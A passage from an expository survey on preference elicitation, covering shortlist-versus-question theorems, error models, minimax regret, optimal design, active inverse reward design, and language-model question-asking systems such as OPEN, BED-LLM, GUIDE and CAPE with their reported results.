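If the shop had to recommend a single laptop, it should choose one of the two moderate ones. But a shortlist of both moderate laptops gives each kind of customer a utility of only 0.6, while a shortlist of the two extreme laptops gives 1.0, because each customer finds an ideal machine on it. Listing the options with the highest individual scores, as many search tools do, can therefore produce the worst possible shortlist.

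Both pairs are worth 1.0 as questions. A customer who prefers the fairly fast laptop to the fairly long-lasting one must be a video editor, so the shop can recommend the fastest machine. This step is the main idea of the proof. Viappiani and Boutilier define a transformation T that replaces each option in a set with whatever the system would recommend if the user picked that option. T replaces the two moderate laptops with the two extreme ones.

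If the user makes no mistakes, the new set T(S) is worth at least as much when used as a shortlist as the old set S is when used as a question. When the system uses S as a question, it uses her answer to choose a recommendation for her. When it shows her T(S), she chooses from all those possible recommendations herself, so she cannot do worse. No set is worth more as a shortlist than as a question, because the system can always recommend the option she picked and may find a better one.

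Now suppose that S is the best shortlist, but that some other set Q of the same size is a better question. Then

shortlist value of T(Q) ≥ question value of Q > question value of S ≥ shortlist value of S.

This would make T(Q) a better shortlist than S, which contradicts the assumption that S was the best. So no question is better than S. The reverse does not hold, because the moderate laptops are an excellent question but a bad shortlist.

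Because of this result, the system doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending. It can show the traveller its best shortlist, and she can either book one of the flights or pick the one closest to what she wants and continue. This is useful because she may lose patience at any time. If the system can ask only once, it doesn't need to calculate a recommendation afterwards, since the flight she picks from the best shortlist is already the best recommendation.

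The system also doesn't need to invent flights, so it can avoid the hypothetical questions that decision scientists often criticise, such as the standard gamble. T replaces imaginary options with available ones, so a question about imaginary flights can never beat the best question about real ones. The same reasoning applies to a question about fares, journeys and seats, because the system could replace each answer with the flight it would book in response. But the argument assumes that the traveller picks correctly from the resulting shortlist, and comparing three full itineraries may be harder than naming her main concern.

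### What happens when the user makes mistakes

The theorem holds almost unchanged under constant errors, where the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability. The best shortlist of at most k options is also the best question of at most k options. A set of fewer than k options may now be better, because each extra option gives the user another chance to make a mistake.

With logistic errors, where bad mistakes are rarer than small ones, the best shortlist is only nearly as good as the best question. The gap can't exceed the utility a user might lose by choosing wrongly from a shortlist, and Viappiani and Boutilier calculate the worst case. A mistake between two nearly equal options loses little utility, and users rarely make mistakes when the options are very different. With γ = 1, the average loss is greatest when the utilities differ by about 1.28. The user then picks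 the wrong option 22% of the time and loses 0.279 on average. For three options the maximum is 0.463. Both figures are inversely proportional to γ, so at γ = 10 they are a tenth as large.

At γ = 1 this is a weak guarantee, because the questions in the traveller's example were worth only 0.51 and 0.91. Actual losses are usually smaller. Viappiani and Boutilier tested pairs from a database of 187 student lodgings, and the average loss from mistakes was 0.17 at γ = 1 and 0.009 at γ = 10. But even a small loss can matter when the questions are worth little. In one of their examples, with five options whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best shortlist at γ = 1 has an EVOI of 0.005 when used as a question, while the best question has an EVOI of 0.020, so the system gets only a quarter of the available benefit by asking about the shortlist. At γ = 10, the same pair is both the best shortlist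 and the best question.

The same idea later proved useful in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best of many options with few trials. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) choose each comparison by the expected utility of the best option in it, which is the value of an error-free shortlist. Looking one question ahead, this choice is optimal if the answers contain no errors and within a constant of optimal if they do. They also proved that, under regularity conditions, the expected shortfall of the final recommendation goes to zero as the number of questions grows. If a popular alternative measure is used to choose the comparisons, the shortfall may never go to zero.

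### From two weeks to a twentieth of a second

The theorem also saves a great deal of computing time. To find the best question by brute force, the system has to consider every possible set of options, update its belief for every answer and then search all the options again for the best recommendation. With 506 options there are about 128,000 pairs and 21 million sets of three. To find the best shortlist, it can leave out the last search, because it only needs to know how much the user would like the options in the set. Viappiani and Boutilier measured the difference:

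| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best shortlist | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy shortlist | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The greedy method starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds whichever option improves the shortlist most. It works well because returns diminish, meaning that a given flight adds less to a long list than to a short one. If answers are error-free, the method therefore achieves at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63% for sets of any size. In the laptop example, it starts with a moderate laptop, adds the extreme one that suits the other kind of customer, and reaches 0.8 out of 1.0.

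Query iteration starts with some set of options and applies T repeatedly until the set stops changing. It has no comparable guarantee, and a bad starting set can leave it stuck on a bad question. For example, a set that contains only the best single option never changes under T, although the system learns nothing from a question with one answer. Starting from options that are each ideal for some plausible user avoids this problem.

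Both fast methods did well with simulated users. When the users answered without error, the greedy method found the best of the 187 lodgings after roughly 10 to 15 pairwise comparisons. With sets of three and fairly noisy answers, the greedy method took about 12 questions and query iteration about 10. On a dataset of 506 homes with noisy answers, however, the greedy method sometimes got stuck on an inferior option. The simulations also favoured the system, because Viappiani and Boutilier gave it the correct prior. The times in the table cover only choosing a question. In later experiments, updating the belief usually took less than a second, but every few questions the system needed 30 to 60 seconds to refresh its sample of possible utility functions.

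*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) criticises this approach for considering only a few possible questions, and instead uses gradient-based optimisation to search for valuable ones.

### Choosing questions without probabilities

Every method so far requires a prior, and a system with a new user may have no good basis for one. The main alternative is minimax regret, the rule from the previous section that recommends the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. To choose a question, the system works out the worst shortfall that could remain after each possible answer and scores the question by the largest of these. It then asks the question with the lowest score.

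In the previous section's example, an hour of travel was worth between $25 and $150 to the traveller, and the recommended $1,300 flight could be at most $50 worse than the best of the four on offer. Suppose the system now asks whether an hour is worth more or less than $87.50 to her. Her answer would halve the range, yielding a full bit of information if all values in the range were equally likely. But the $1,300 flight remains the best recommendation after either answer, and if she says "less", it could still be $50 worse than the best. Asking her instead to choose between that flight and the 30-hour one for $1,100 would split the range very unevenly, at about $33, but it would remove all the remaining regret, because whichever flight she picks is the best of the four.

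Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best shortlist is the best question in this setting too. A shortlist's maximum regret is the furthest its best option for the user could fall short of the best option overall. In their example, each of five options has scores on two features, and the user's weight on the first feature can be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest going to the second. The safest single recommendation scores (0.5, 0.3). No user would consider it the best of the five, but it is never more than 0.5 worse than the best. Two other options, scoring (0.35, 0.68) and (1, 0), are riskier on their own, with maximum regrets of 0.65 and 0.75. Together, they have a maximum regret of only 0.07, because each suits the users whom the other would disappoint. Any pair that includes the safest single option has a maximum regret of at least 0.45.

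A rule that takes less computation is to ask the user to compare the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most. In this example, that question leaves a regret of at most 0.1, nearly as good as the 0.07 that the best question achieves. In simulations with the student lodgings and sets of three, an extension of this rule recommended the best lodging after about 25 questions, but it took about 35 to bring the maximum regret down to zero, which guarantees that the recommendation is the best. With sets of five, it recommended the best lodging after 10 questions and reached zero regret after 20. Few people would answer 35 questions about a flat, so in practice a system would have to stop at some acceptable level of regret.

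The main weakness of minimax regret is that it relies on error-free answers, so it can't recover from an accidental tap. A Bayesian system can, but it needs a prior and a response model, and either may be wrong.

### Planning a whole batch of comparisons

Developers who collect comparisons from hundreds of raters often have to prepare the questions before anyone has answered. Statisticians call the problem of choosing these questions well optimal design. In the usual setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the aim is to estimate the weights as precisely as possible.

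The best-known criterion is D-optimality. Suppose a rater compares two answers whose features differ by the vector d. If all comparisons are about equally hard, each one adds the matrix ddᵀ to a running total V, called the information matrix. After all the questions, the plausible weights form a region around the estimate whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(V). A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant, which minimizes the region's volume.

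For example, suppose a developer can ask for 100 comparisons between flights. In m of them the flights differ by one unit of fare, and in the other 100 − m they differ by one unit of journey time. The determinant is then m(100 − m). If all 100 comparisons are about fare, the determinant is zero because they provide no information about the value of time. A 90–10 split gives 900 and an even split gives 2,500, so the region is 40% smaller with the even split.

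*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends optimal design from single items to lists, where each list is a question with several candidate answers. The design sets the probability of showing each list to raters. The method works whether raters score each answer or rank the whole list, and the researchers tested it on existing question-answering problems. It suits many people answering in parallel better than one traveller, because a fixed design cannot adjust to her first answer. D-optimality also has the same weakness as information gain, since it rewards learning about every weight, whether or not that weight affects a decision.

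### Looking several questions ahead

Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem covers the case where a system asks one question and then makes a decision. A system that always asks the best next question may still ask a poor series of questions, or stop too early.

Suppose a system can book a safe flight with a utility of 0.6 or a riskier one. The riskier flight has a utility of 1 if the traveller has a visa for the country where it connects and is willing to spend a night in an airport hotel, and 0 otherwise. The system assigns each condition a 50% probability, independent of the other, so the riskier flight has an expected utility of 0.25. If the system asks only about the visa and she says she has one, this rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. The same is true if it asks only about the hotel. Each question alone has an EVOI of zero, so a system that looks one step ahead will ask neither and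 book the safe flight. But there is a 25% chance that both answers are yes, in which case she would gain 0.4, so asking both questions is worth 0.1.

Boutilier's formulation, described in the first section, handles such cases in principle by treating the entire conversation as one planning problem. In practice, the number of possible conversations grows too fast. Ten flights make 45 pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are 90 possible conversations of one question and about 66 million of four.

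*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles this with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The system builds a tree of possible questions and answers, starting from its current information about the user. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds a new question at the end, simulates the rest of the conversation and uses the result to update the scores of the questions along that branch. When time runs out, it asks whichever possible next question has the best average score. It plans again after the user replies.

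Wang and colleagues compared this method with six others in simulations with 6 to 10 alternatives, 2 to 5 criteria and up to 8 questions. It left the least uncertainty on average by all three of their measures, and its lead generally grew with the number of questions. They score a question by how much they expect it to reduce the variance of the system's estimates. The method is therefore good at planning questions to learn the user's full preferences, but it may ask several questions about something that doesn't affect the decision.

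Planning ahead may add little when the only goal is to reduce uncertainty. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that asks yes-or-no questions to check health predictions from wearable devices, picks each question by its immediate information gain. On synthetic data, this achieved 94% of the information gain of planning three steps ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. The visa example suggests that this result may not hold for decision quality. Each of its two questions yields a full bit, so a system that picks questions by information gain would ask both, but one that picks them by immediate EVOI would lose the entire benefit.

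### Letting the user choose among goals

The options in a choice question can be reward functions instead of flights, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018). People then pick the goal the AI system will pursue rather than one of its results.

Their example also involves booking flights. Alice is designing a shopping assistant. She likes low fares, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and on a set of practice flights it picks one for $6 that she doesn't want. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one for her. She thinks she has finished. But she forgot to mention red-eyes, and none of the assistant's practice picks alerted her to the omission, so the next time it shops, it buys a cheap red-eye.

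An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats a reward function like Alice's as evidence of what she might really want instead of taking it literally. It assumes only that the function leads to good behaviour on the practice flights. This makes the system suitably unsure about red-eyes, but it can't resolve that uncertainty, because it learns only that the nonstop flight was the best of the practice flights, not how Alice would compare the others.

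Active inverse reward design gets this information by restricting her choice. Suppose the system has already learned that she dislikes layovers. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops but put different weights on price and red-eyes. One would make the assistant buy the $6 flight, and the other would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the $8 one, so she picks the function that leads to it. The system infers that avoiding a red-eye matters more to her than the difference in price, and later avoids the cheap red-eye.

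To interpret her pick, Mindermann and colleagues use the logistic model from the previous section, writing β for γ. The utility of a reward function is the true value of the behaviour it would produce on the practice flights:

P(she picks w) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour that w produces).

Alice can therefore compare what the assistant would do under each function and choose the result she likes better, without judging whether −3 is the right weight for a red-eye. The formula also allows the true reward function to be more complicated than any of the options, since the system learns only from the behaviour the options lead to.

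The system chooses its questions by information gain. This suits the task because the assistant will later shop among flights that nobody has seen yet, so there is no single booking to improve. In the experiments, each question offered five options from a pool of 100 reward functions, which allows about 75 million questions. The system started with one function at random and kept adding the one that raised the information gain most, which takes only a few hundred evaluations instead of 75 million. The questions it found were as good as the best of 10,000 random ones. The system also worked out beforehand what each function in the pool would lead to, so it didn't have to plan while the user waited.

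Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In one, the assistant chose from 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. In the other, a robot moved around a grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The system considered a million possible reward functions, asked 20 questions, and then had to perform well in new environments.

Even randomly chosen questions with few options beat the original inverse reward design after as few as five answers. For the first question, a larger set of options worked better because it quickly showed which behaviour was best. After that, questions with few options were more useful because they revealed preferences among the inferior behaviours. Actively chosen questions did much better than random ones, especially late in the process, when a random question was unlikely to address the little that was still uncertain.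 In many cases the system identified the true reward function completely.

The researchers also tried a second type of question, in which the user sets the weight of one or a few features, for example with a slider, while the system fixes the others. This worked well even when the user could adjust only one feature. It also let the system learn a true reward function with hundreds of interactions between features, although every function it showed the user was a simple weighted sum. When the researchers made the system assume that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident but performed badly, like the robot in the previous section whose hypotheses left out the distance to the table.

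The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments, generating their answers from the same formula, with the same value of β, that the system used to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method works for people who behave exactly as it assumes, which no real person does. Large sets of options looked better than they should have because the simulated users never got tired or confused by them, an assumption Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They also note that real users may struggle to compare two reward functions that lead to very different bad behaviours, and that the method is more than a simple choice of flight usually requires. The method also cannot learn about a feature that is missing from the practice environment. If none of Alice's practice flights has an overnight leg, a reward function leads to the same behaviour whether or not it penalises red-eyes,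 so her choices cannot reveal that she dislikes them. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to reduce this problem by letting the system design the practice environments as well as the questions.

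## How language models write the questions and options

In the flight examples so far, somebody had already chosen fare, journey time and comfort as the features to ask about. The methods in the previous section can find a good question among millions, but they cannot add a feature that their designer forgot. Listing the features is manageable for flights and student lodgings, which come with a database of them, but harder for news articles or films, where it isn't obvious what the features should be.

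A language model can list plausible features of almost anything in seconds and put the questions into ordinary English. But models that run the whole conversation themselves often choose poor questions, repeating themselves or spending several turns on one narrow topic. Several recent systems therefore use the language model for ideas and wording, and a separate calculation to decide what to ask.

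### Features from the model, questions from the calculation

An early system of this kind is OPEN, which Handa, Gal and colleagues presented in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). They used it to learn which news articles a person would like to read.

GPT-4 first reads a description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, from most to least important. OPEN gives each feature a weight, positive if the user likes it and negative if she dislikes it. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, so the system initially treats her liking science and disliking it as equally likely. The curves are wider for features near the top of the list, because Handa and colleagues assume that people's preferences differ more on important features.

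OPEN then uses a Bayesian model to pick the question with the highest information gain. Each question offers two options, and each option combines two of the ten features, which allows 45 options and 990 questions. The chosen question is two rows of zeros and ones, so GPT-4 turns it into a sentence and writes examples for each option. For our traveller, one option might be a late departure with free baggage, and the other a short layover with a window seat. When the user picks an option, OPEN updates its weights with the logistic model and picks the next question. To predict whether the user will like a real article, OPEN has a language model record which features the article has, then adds up their weights.

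Handa and colleagues tested several versions with about 40 people each. The design followed GATE, an earlier experiment in which language models asked people about their preferences. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. The score was the improvement in predicting those choices, added up over the conversation, so a method scored higher if the predictions improved earlier.

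The full system did best. Predictions improved less when GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself, and also when it made the predictions from OPEN's questions and answers, so GPT-4 was worse both at choosing comparisons and at using the answers. In a third version, people saw the rows of zeros and ones with a key to the features. These people did much worse, and one described being "thoroughly confused".

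OPEN came out ahead because its explicit weights made better use of simple answers, not because of the multiple-choice format. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, including the ones OPEN had selected. OPEN's weights, however, can't process free text.

Participants did not reliably judge how well the questions covered their preferences. Those who answered GPT-4's comparisons rated the coverage highly at first, but their ratings fell significantly once they saw the test articles. Participants' own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices less accurately than OPEN's weights did.

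OPEN keeps the same ten features throughout the conversation. If a reader cares most about local news and GPT-4 left it off the list, the system will never ask about it.

### Hypotheses in plain text

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) removes the feature list and lets a hypothesis be any piece of text, such as the name of an animal in a guessing game or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. "BED" stands for Bayesian experimental design, the theory behind choosing questions by information gain.

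Choudhury and colleagues found two problems with getting hypotheses by simply showing a language model the conversation and asking what the user might have in mind. First, the suggestions were too narrow. When the researchers asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted the answers so far, it mostly repeated a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Second, some suggestions contradicted earlier answers. In one game, the user had said the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

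BED-LLM asks the model for a batch of varied hypotheses in a single list. For each hypothesis, the model then estimates how likely each earlier answer would be if the hypothesis were true. BED-LLM drops the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 20%. It keeps hypotheses from the previous turn that still fit, and generates more if there are too few. It then assigns equal probability to all the remaining hypotheses.

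This is cruder than Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that gave the user's answer a 25% chance counts as much afterwards as one that gave it 95%, while one that gave it 19% is eliminated. An accidental tap can therefore permanently eliminate the true hypothesis, as in the error-free response model.

To choose a question in the guessing game, the system has the language model write 15 candidates that would split the current hypotheses into roughly equal groups. For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of every answer under every hypothesis. These estimates are enough to compute the second information-gain formula given earlier, which subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a game about celebrities. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether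 the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who the person is would barely help predict the answer. Several earlier methods left out the second term and would have rated the two questions about equally.

The calculation is also why BED-LLM asks only multiple-choice questions. If the possible answers are the letters A to E, the system can read the probability of each letter directly from the language model. A free-text answer could be worded in countless ways, many of which mean the same thing.

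The system could also work in the other direction, taking each possible answer and having the model estimate the probabilities of the hypotheses given that answer. The two directions give different results because a language model's probabilities are not consistent. GPT-4o identified 70 of 100 animals within 20 questions in this direction, compared with 93 in the original one.

Choudhury and colleagues compared BED-LLM with several other ways of playing. The table gives the share of 100 targets in each category that GPT-4o identified within 20 questions:

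| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting for the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM with GPT-4o picking among the candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |

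BED-LLM did best in every category with all six language models, beating direct prompting by an average of 37 percentage points. The last two rows show that both the check and the calculation matter. Without the check, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than with no calculation at all, because careful scoring helps little when the hypotheses contradict what the user has said. When GPT-4o chose from the same candidates by its own judgement, it scored 22 to 36 points lower. However, BED-LLM is slower than direct prompting. With another model, Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting.

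A second language model answered all the questions in these games. BED-LLM still did better than the other methods even when the two models were different, which is somewhat reassuring because a real person's answers will also differ from the system's predictions. But a guessing game has a definite solution, such as a giraffe, and most questions about it have a clear answer, whereas preferences are vaguer.

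The researchers therefore ran a second test on film preferences. They took the ratings of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. The system could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and a fifth, "none of the above". At each turn it compared eight candidate questions, aiming to use at least five hypothetical profiles. After each answer, it recommended ten films. A language model that could see the hidden paragraph answered the questions and rated the films from 1 to 5.

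BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from direct prompting, although its advantage looked smaller than in the guessing games. The advantage was clearest when the asking and answering models came from different families. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable the answer was did no better than direct prompting. Many questions about taste, such as what a user's favourite ice cream is, have answers that are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to films, so the second term of the formula matters more here. The tastes came from real people, but they never answered a question or judged a recommendation. The test shows that the method can recover a written description of someone's taste, which may leave out things the person would have mentioned.

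### A starting model built from data

Tiwari and Jabarian object to OPEN because features that a language model invents may sound sensible without predicting what people choose. Their system, GUIDE, gets its starting model from data on real decision-makers, in this case a survey of investors.

A rule-learning program searches the survey for groups whose answers differ from the average. Suppose investors aged 55 and over score 12 points below average on a 100-point measure of how far ahead they plan, and 80% of them are below the average. The program then writes a rule that older investors have shorter time horizons, with a confidence of 0.8. By default it ignores differences under 10 points and groups smaller than 5% of the sample. A developer reads each rule as an English sentence and can accept, edit or delete it. When a new client belongs to one of the groups, the approved rules shift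 the prior.

GUIDE also asks more kinds of question than OPEN. It can ask the client to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, confirm a strict limit, or explain something in free text. To compare these questions, it calculates how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the available portfolios. It spends at least the first two turns finding out which dimensions the client cares about before measuring how much each one matters.

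Firm limits are a useful addition to a weighted sum. With weights alone, a low enough fare can make up for any drawback, including a staircase that the traveller in a wheelchair cannot climb. A firm limit rules out that flight whatever its other merits.

Tiwari and Jabarian tested GUIDE on five types of simulated investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from and 50 runs for each type. Claude Sonnet 5 played the clients. The table shows the average regret:

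| Questions asked | OPEN | GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey data and no search for dimensions | GUIDE with comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Most of the early advantage comes from the survey data and the search for dimensions. Mixing question types adds almost nothing by the fifth question and does harm later, when the full system's regret more than doubles while regret stays low for the version that asks only comparisons. Tiwari and Jabarian think that a type of question the system hasn't used recently can look informative even when the system's belief is already accurate, and that the answer then makes the belief less accurate. GUIDE normally stops before this happens, but they switched off the stopping rule so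 that every method asked 15 questions.

The comparison with OPEN is uneven. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and had to describe every portfolio with ten yes-or-no features. The simulated investors' true utilities were also weighted sums of portfolio features, as GUIDE assumes.

### Training a model to ask

All these systems use a language model without further training and add calculations around it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model itself to ask better questions.

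Their method borrows an idea from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by restoring pictures that have been gradually covered in noise. It does something similar with a written profile of a film viewer, removing facts instead of adding noise. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorts the facts in the profile from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then delete the facts one by one, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produces a training example, with the incomplete profile as the input and the question that would recover the missing fact as the correct output. For example, a traveller's profile might list a preference for short trips, then for morning departures, then for a particular airline. The model being trained should learn to ask which airlines she likes when only the airline is missing, and to start with the length of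 the trip when everything is missing.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained Gemma, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples. They then had it ask a simulated user up to ten questions and compared the reconstructed profile with the original. Training raised the score on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording, from 0.40 to 0.68, and on BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model also learned the intended order: it tended to ask about genres and decades first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects.

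This approach needs no hypotheses or scoring during the conversation, so each question is quick to produce. But the model learns to ask only about the kinds of facts in the training profiles. When the simulated user can't find an answer in the profile, the system records "No Preference", although a viewer whose profile doesn't mention subtitles may still care about them. The scores also measure overlap with the wording of the profile, so they don't show which facts would change a recommendation.

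### How well models do unaided

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, measured how well ordinary chat models uncover preferences without any of this machinery. In their main test, a simulated user asks for advice and has one to three preferences that the request doesn't mention. The assistant may ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and drafts an answer after each reply. It succeeds if a draft satisfies every hidden preference. These are the success rates for two of the four models tested:

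| Topic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one preference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, three preferences | GPT-4o-mini, one preference | GPT-4o-mini, three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 100% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| Personal finance | 87% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Pet ownership | 93% | 73% | 87% | 70% |
| Restaurants while travelling | 87% | 67% | 90% | 40% |
| Shopping | 60% | 50% | 63% | 27% |

The topic matters at least as much as the model. One likely reason is that medical questions have a standard list of things to check, while a shopper's hidden preference could concern almost anything. The figures are rough because each topic had only ten users, and because GPT-4o, which judged the answers, followed its instructions in only 74% of the conversations the researchers checked.

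In one example, a visitor to Mumbai wants restaurant recommendations and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, and discovered the preference with its third question, which was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed up its first question by asking which Indian regions the visitor was curious about, then asked about dishes from one region, then about festivals. It didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Scoring questions by information gain should prevent this kind of repetitive narrowing.

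But better questions would not have fixed every error. The most common errors occurred after the model had identified a preference, when it either failed to use that preference later in the conversation or only partly accounted for it in its answer.

All four models in the benchmark are old, and newer ones seem to need less help. Tiwari and Jabarian also let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini question the simulated investors without GUIDE. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investor types, a young investor willing to take risks and a cautious retiree. For the other three, it was only competitive with the unaided models.

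### Wishes that nobody listed

A language model can suggest far more possibilities than a designer with a fixed list, but it can still miss one. Suppose the traveller uses a wheelchair and the system writes five profiles of possible travellers, the minimum that BED-LLM aimed for in the film test. If each profile has a one-in-fifty chance of mentioning step-free access, there is a 90% chance that none of the five will. With 15 profiles, the chance is still 74%. Asking the model for variety should make a miss less likely, but only if the profiles vary in access needs.

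The scoring can then make the gap harder to find. Suppose the language model does include "Do you need a step-free route?" among its candidate questions. All five profiles lead to the same predicted answer, almost certainly "no", so the expected information gain is close to zero and the system asks about something else. An unaided model that routinely asked about special requirements, as GPT-4o-mini asked about diet in the Mumbai example, would have learned the answer.

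If the system asks the traveller to choose among a lower fare, a shorter journey, a roomier seat and a flexible ticket, a fifth option, "none of the above", lets her avoid giving a misleading answer. If she picks it, BED-LLM's check against earlier answers removes every profile that gave that answer a probability below 20%. If no profiles are left, the language model has to write new ones that take her reply into account. These can add possibilities partway through the conversation, which an update by Bayes' rule alone cannot do.

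The same language model still writes the new profiles, and her answer gives it very little information. Suppose she is equally likely to have any one of 20 less common wishes. "None of the above" leaves all 20 open, which is 4.3 bits of uncertainty. A question with five options can remove at most 2.3 bits, so the system needs at least two more questions even if the model comes up with all 20. The system may also wrongly conclude that she is fussy, because an original profile of a fussy traveller who often rejects what is on offer would pass the check.

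A more serious problem is that she may have no reason to choose "none of the above". She may prefer a lower fare to the other three options and say so. The system would then interpret her honest answer correctly but still not know that she can't use stairs. People answering surveys may also settle for a listed option that fits badly. Every question in BED-LLM's film test included the fifth option, so the test can't measure how much difference it made.

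An option can also be so vague that people read it differently. "More comfort" might mean legroom to one traveller, a quiet cabin to another and a route without stairs to a third. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of vagueness in criteria for school essays. Criteria that people rated as more open to interpretation also drew a wider range of interpretations from other people, with a correlation of 0.73. The paper's system, AttriFy, has a language model write ten different readings of a description, estimates vagueness from how much they differ, and asks for clarification when they differ too much. But from one answer to the next, the estimated vagueness rose about as often as it fell, possibly because people added new conditions as they explained themselves.

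One remedy is to let users raise things that the system didn't ask about. Tsaknakis and colleagues tried this in a version of their benchmark where the assistant had to summarise a text to suit a simulated user. Normally the user could only answer questions, but in the alternative version they saw a draft at each turn and could comment on it instead. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. However, the simulated users always knew what was missing from a draft because they had a complete list of their own preferences, while a real traveller might not notice that an itinerary has no information about stairs.

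The evidence from real users is less clear. AttriFy regularly invites people to suggest something its questions missed. In one study, 32 people tried both AttriFy and an ordinary chat with a language model, and their ratings of how well they could express what they meant did not differ significantly between the two. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose AttriFy, 16 chose the chat and 4 had no preference. One participant complained that AttriFy got stuck on whether essays should leave loose ends, which "wasn't something I was interested in at all". The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inviting suggestions.

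Even a wish that the user states outright may have no effect. GUIDE accepts free text and can add a new dimension, but only if it can express that dimension through features already recorded for the available options. If the flight database contains nothing about stairs, a system built this way would reject "step-free connection" and log the rejection for the developer. It would need information about the airports from another source before it could book her a suitable flight.

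## How a few answers change what the system does

After five questions, the system knows five of the traveller's many preferences. It has to estimate the rest, then change what it does based on the completed profile.

The second step has been simple so far because the system could score every flight or, in active inverse reward design, maximise the reward function it had inferred. But an assistant that writes explanations or handles many kinds of requests has no short list of finished options to score, so it needs another way to use what it has learned.

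### Filling in the preferences nobody asked about

Suppose an airline has complete profiles of 100 earlier travellers, of whom 50 dislike long layovers. Of the 40 who avoid night flights, 32 dislike long layovers, compared with 18 of the other 60. If a new traveller says she avoids night flights, the system can raise the probability that she dislikes long layovers from 50% to 80% without asking her about layovers. If she says she doesn't mind night flights, the probability falls to 30%.

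CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, does this for many preferences at once about how an assistant should explain something. For example, a physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat lower back pain, but the therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions.

Before it meets a new user, CAPE studies complete profiles of other people. For each preference c, it fits a linear formula:

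predicted value of c = β_c · z,

where z records which other preferences the user has stated and how strong they are, and β_c holds the weights learned from the earlier profiles. Each formula has only 29 weights, which comes to about 12,000 for all the preferences in the study. When the new user answers a question, CAPE adds the answer to z and recalculates every prediction, along with its uncertainty. It needs no retraining, and it uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next question.

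In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE's first question to both is how much they want a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. One user answers 5, so the next question is about humour, while the other answers 1 and gets a question about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has identified all three of each user's preferences.

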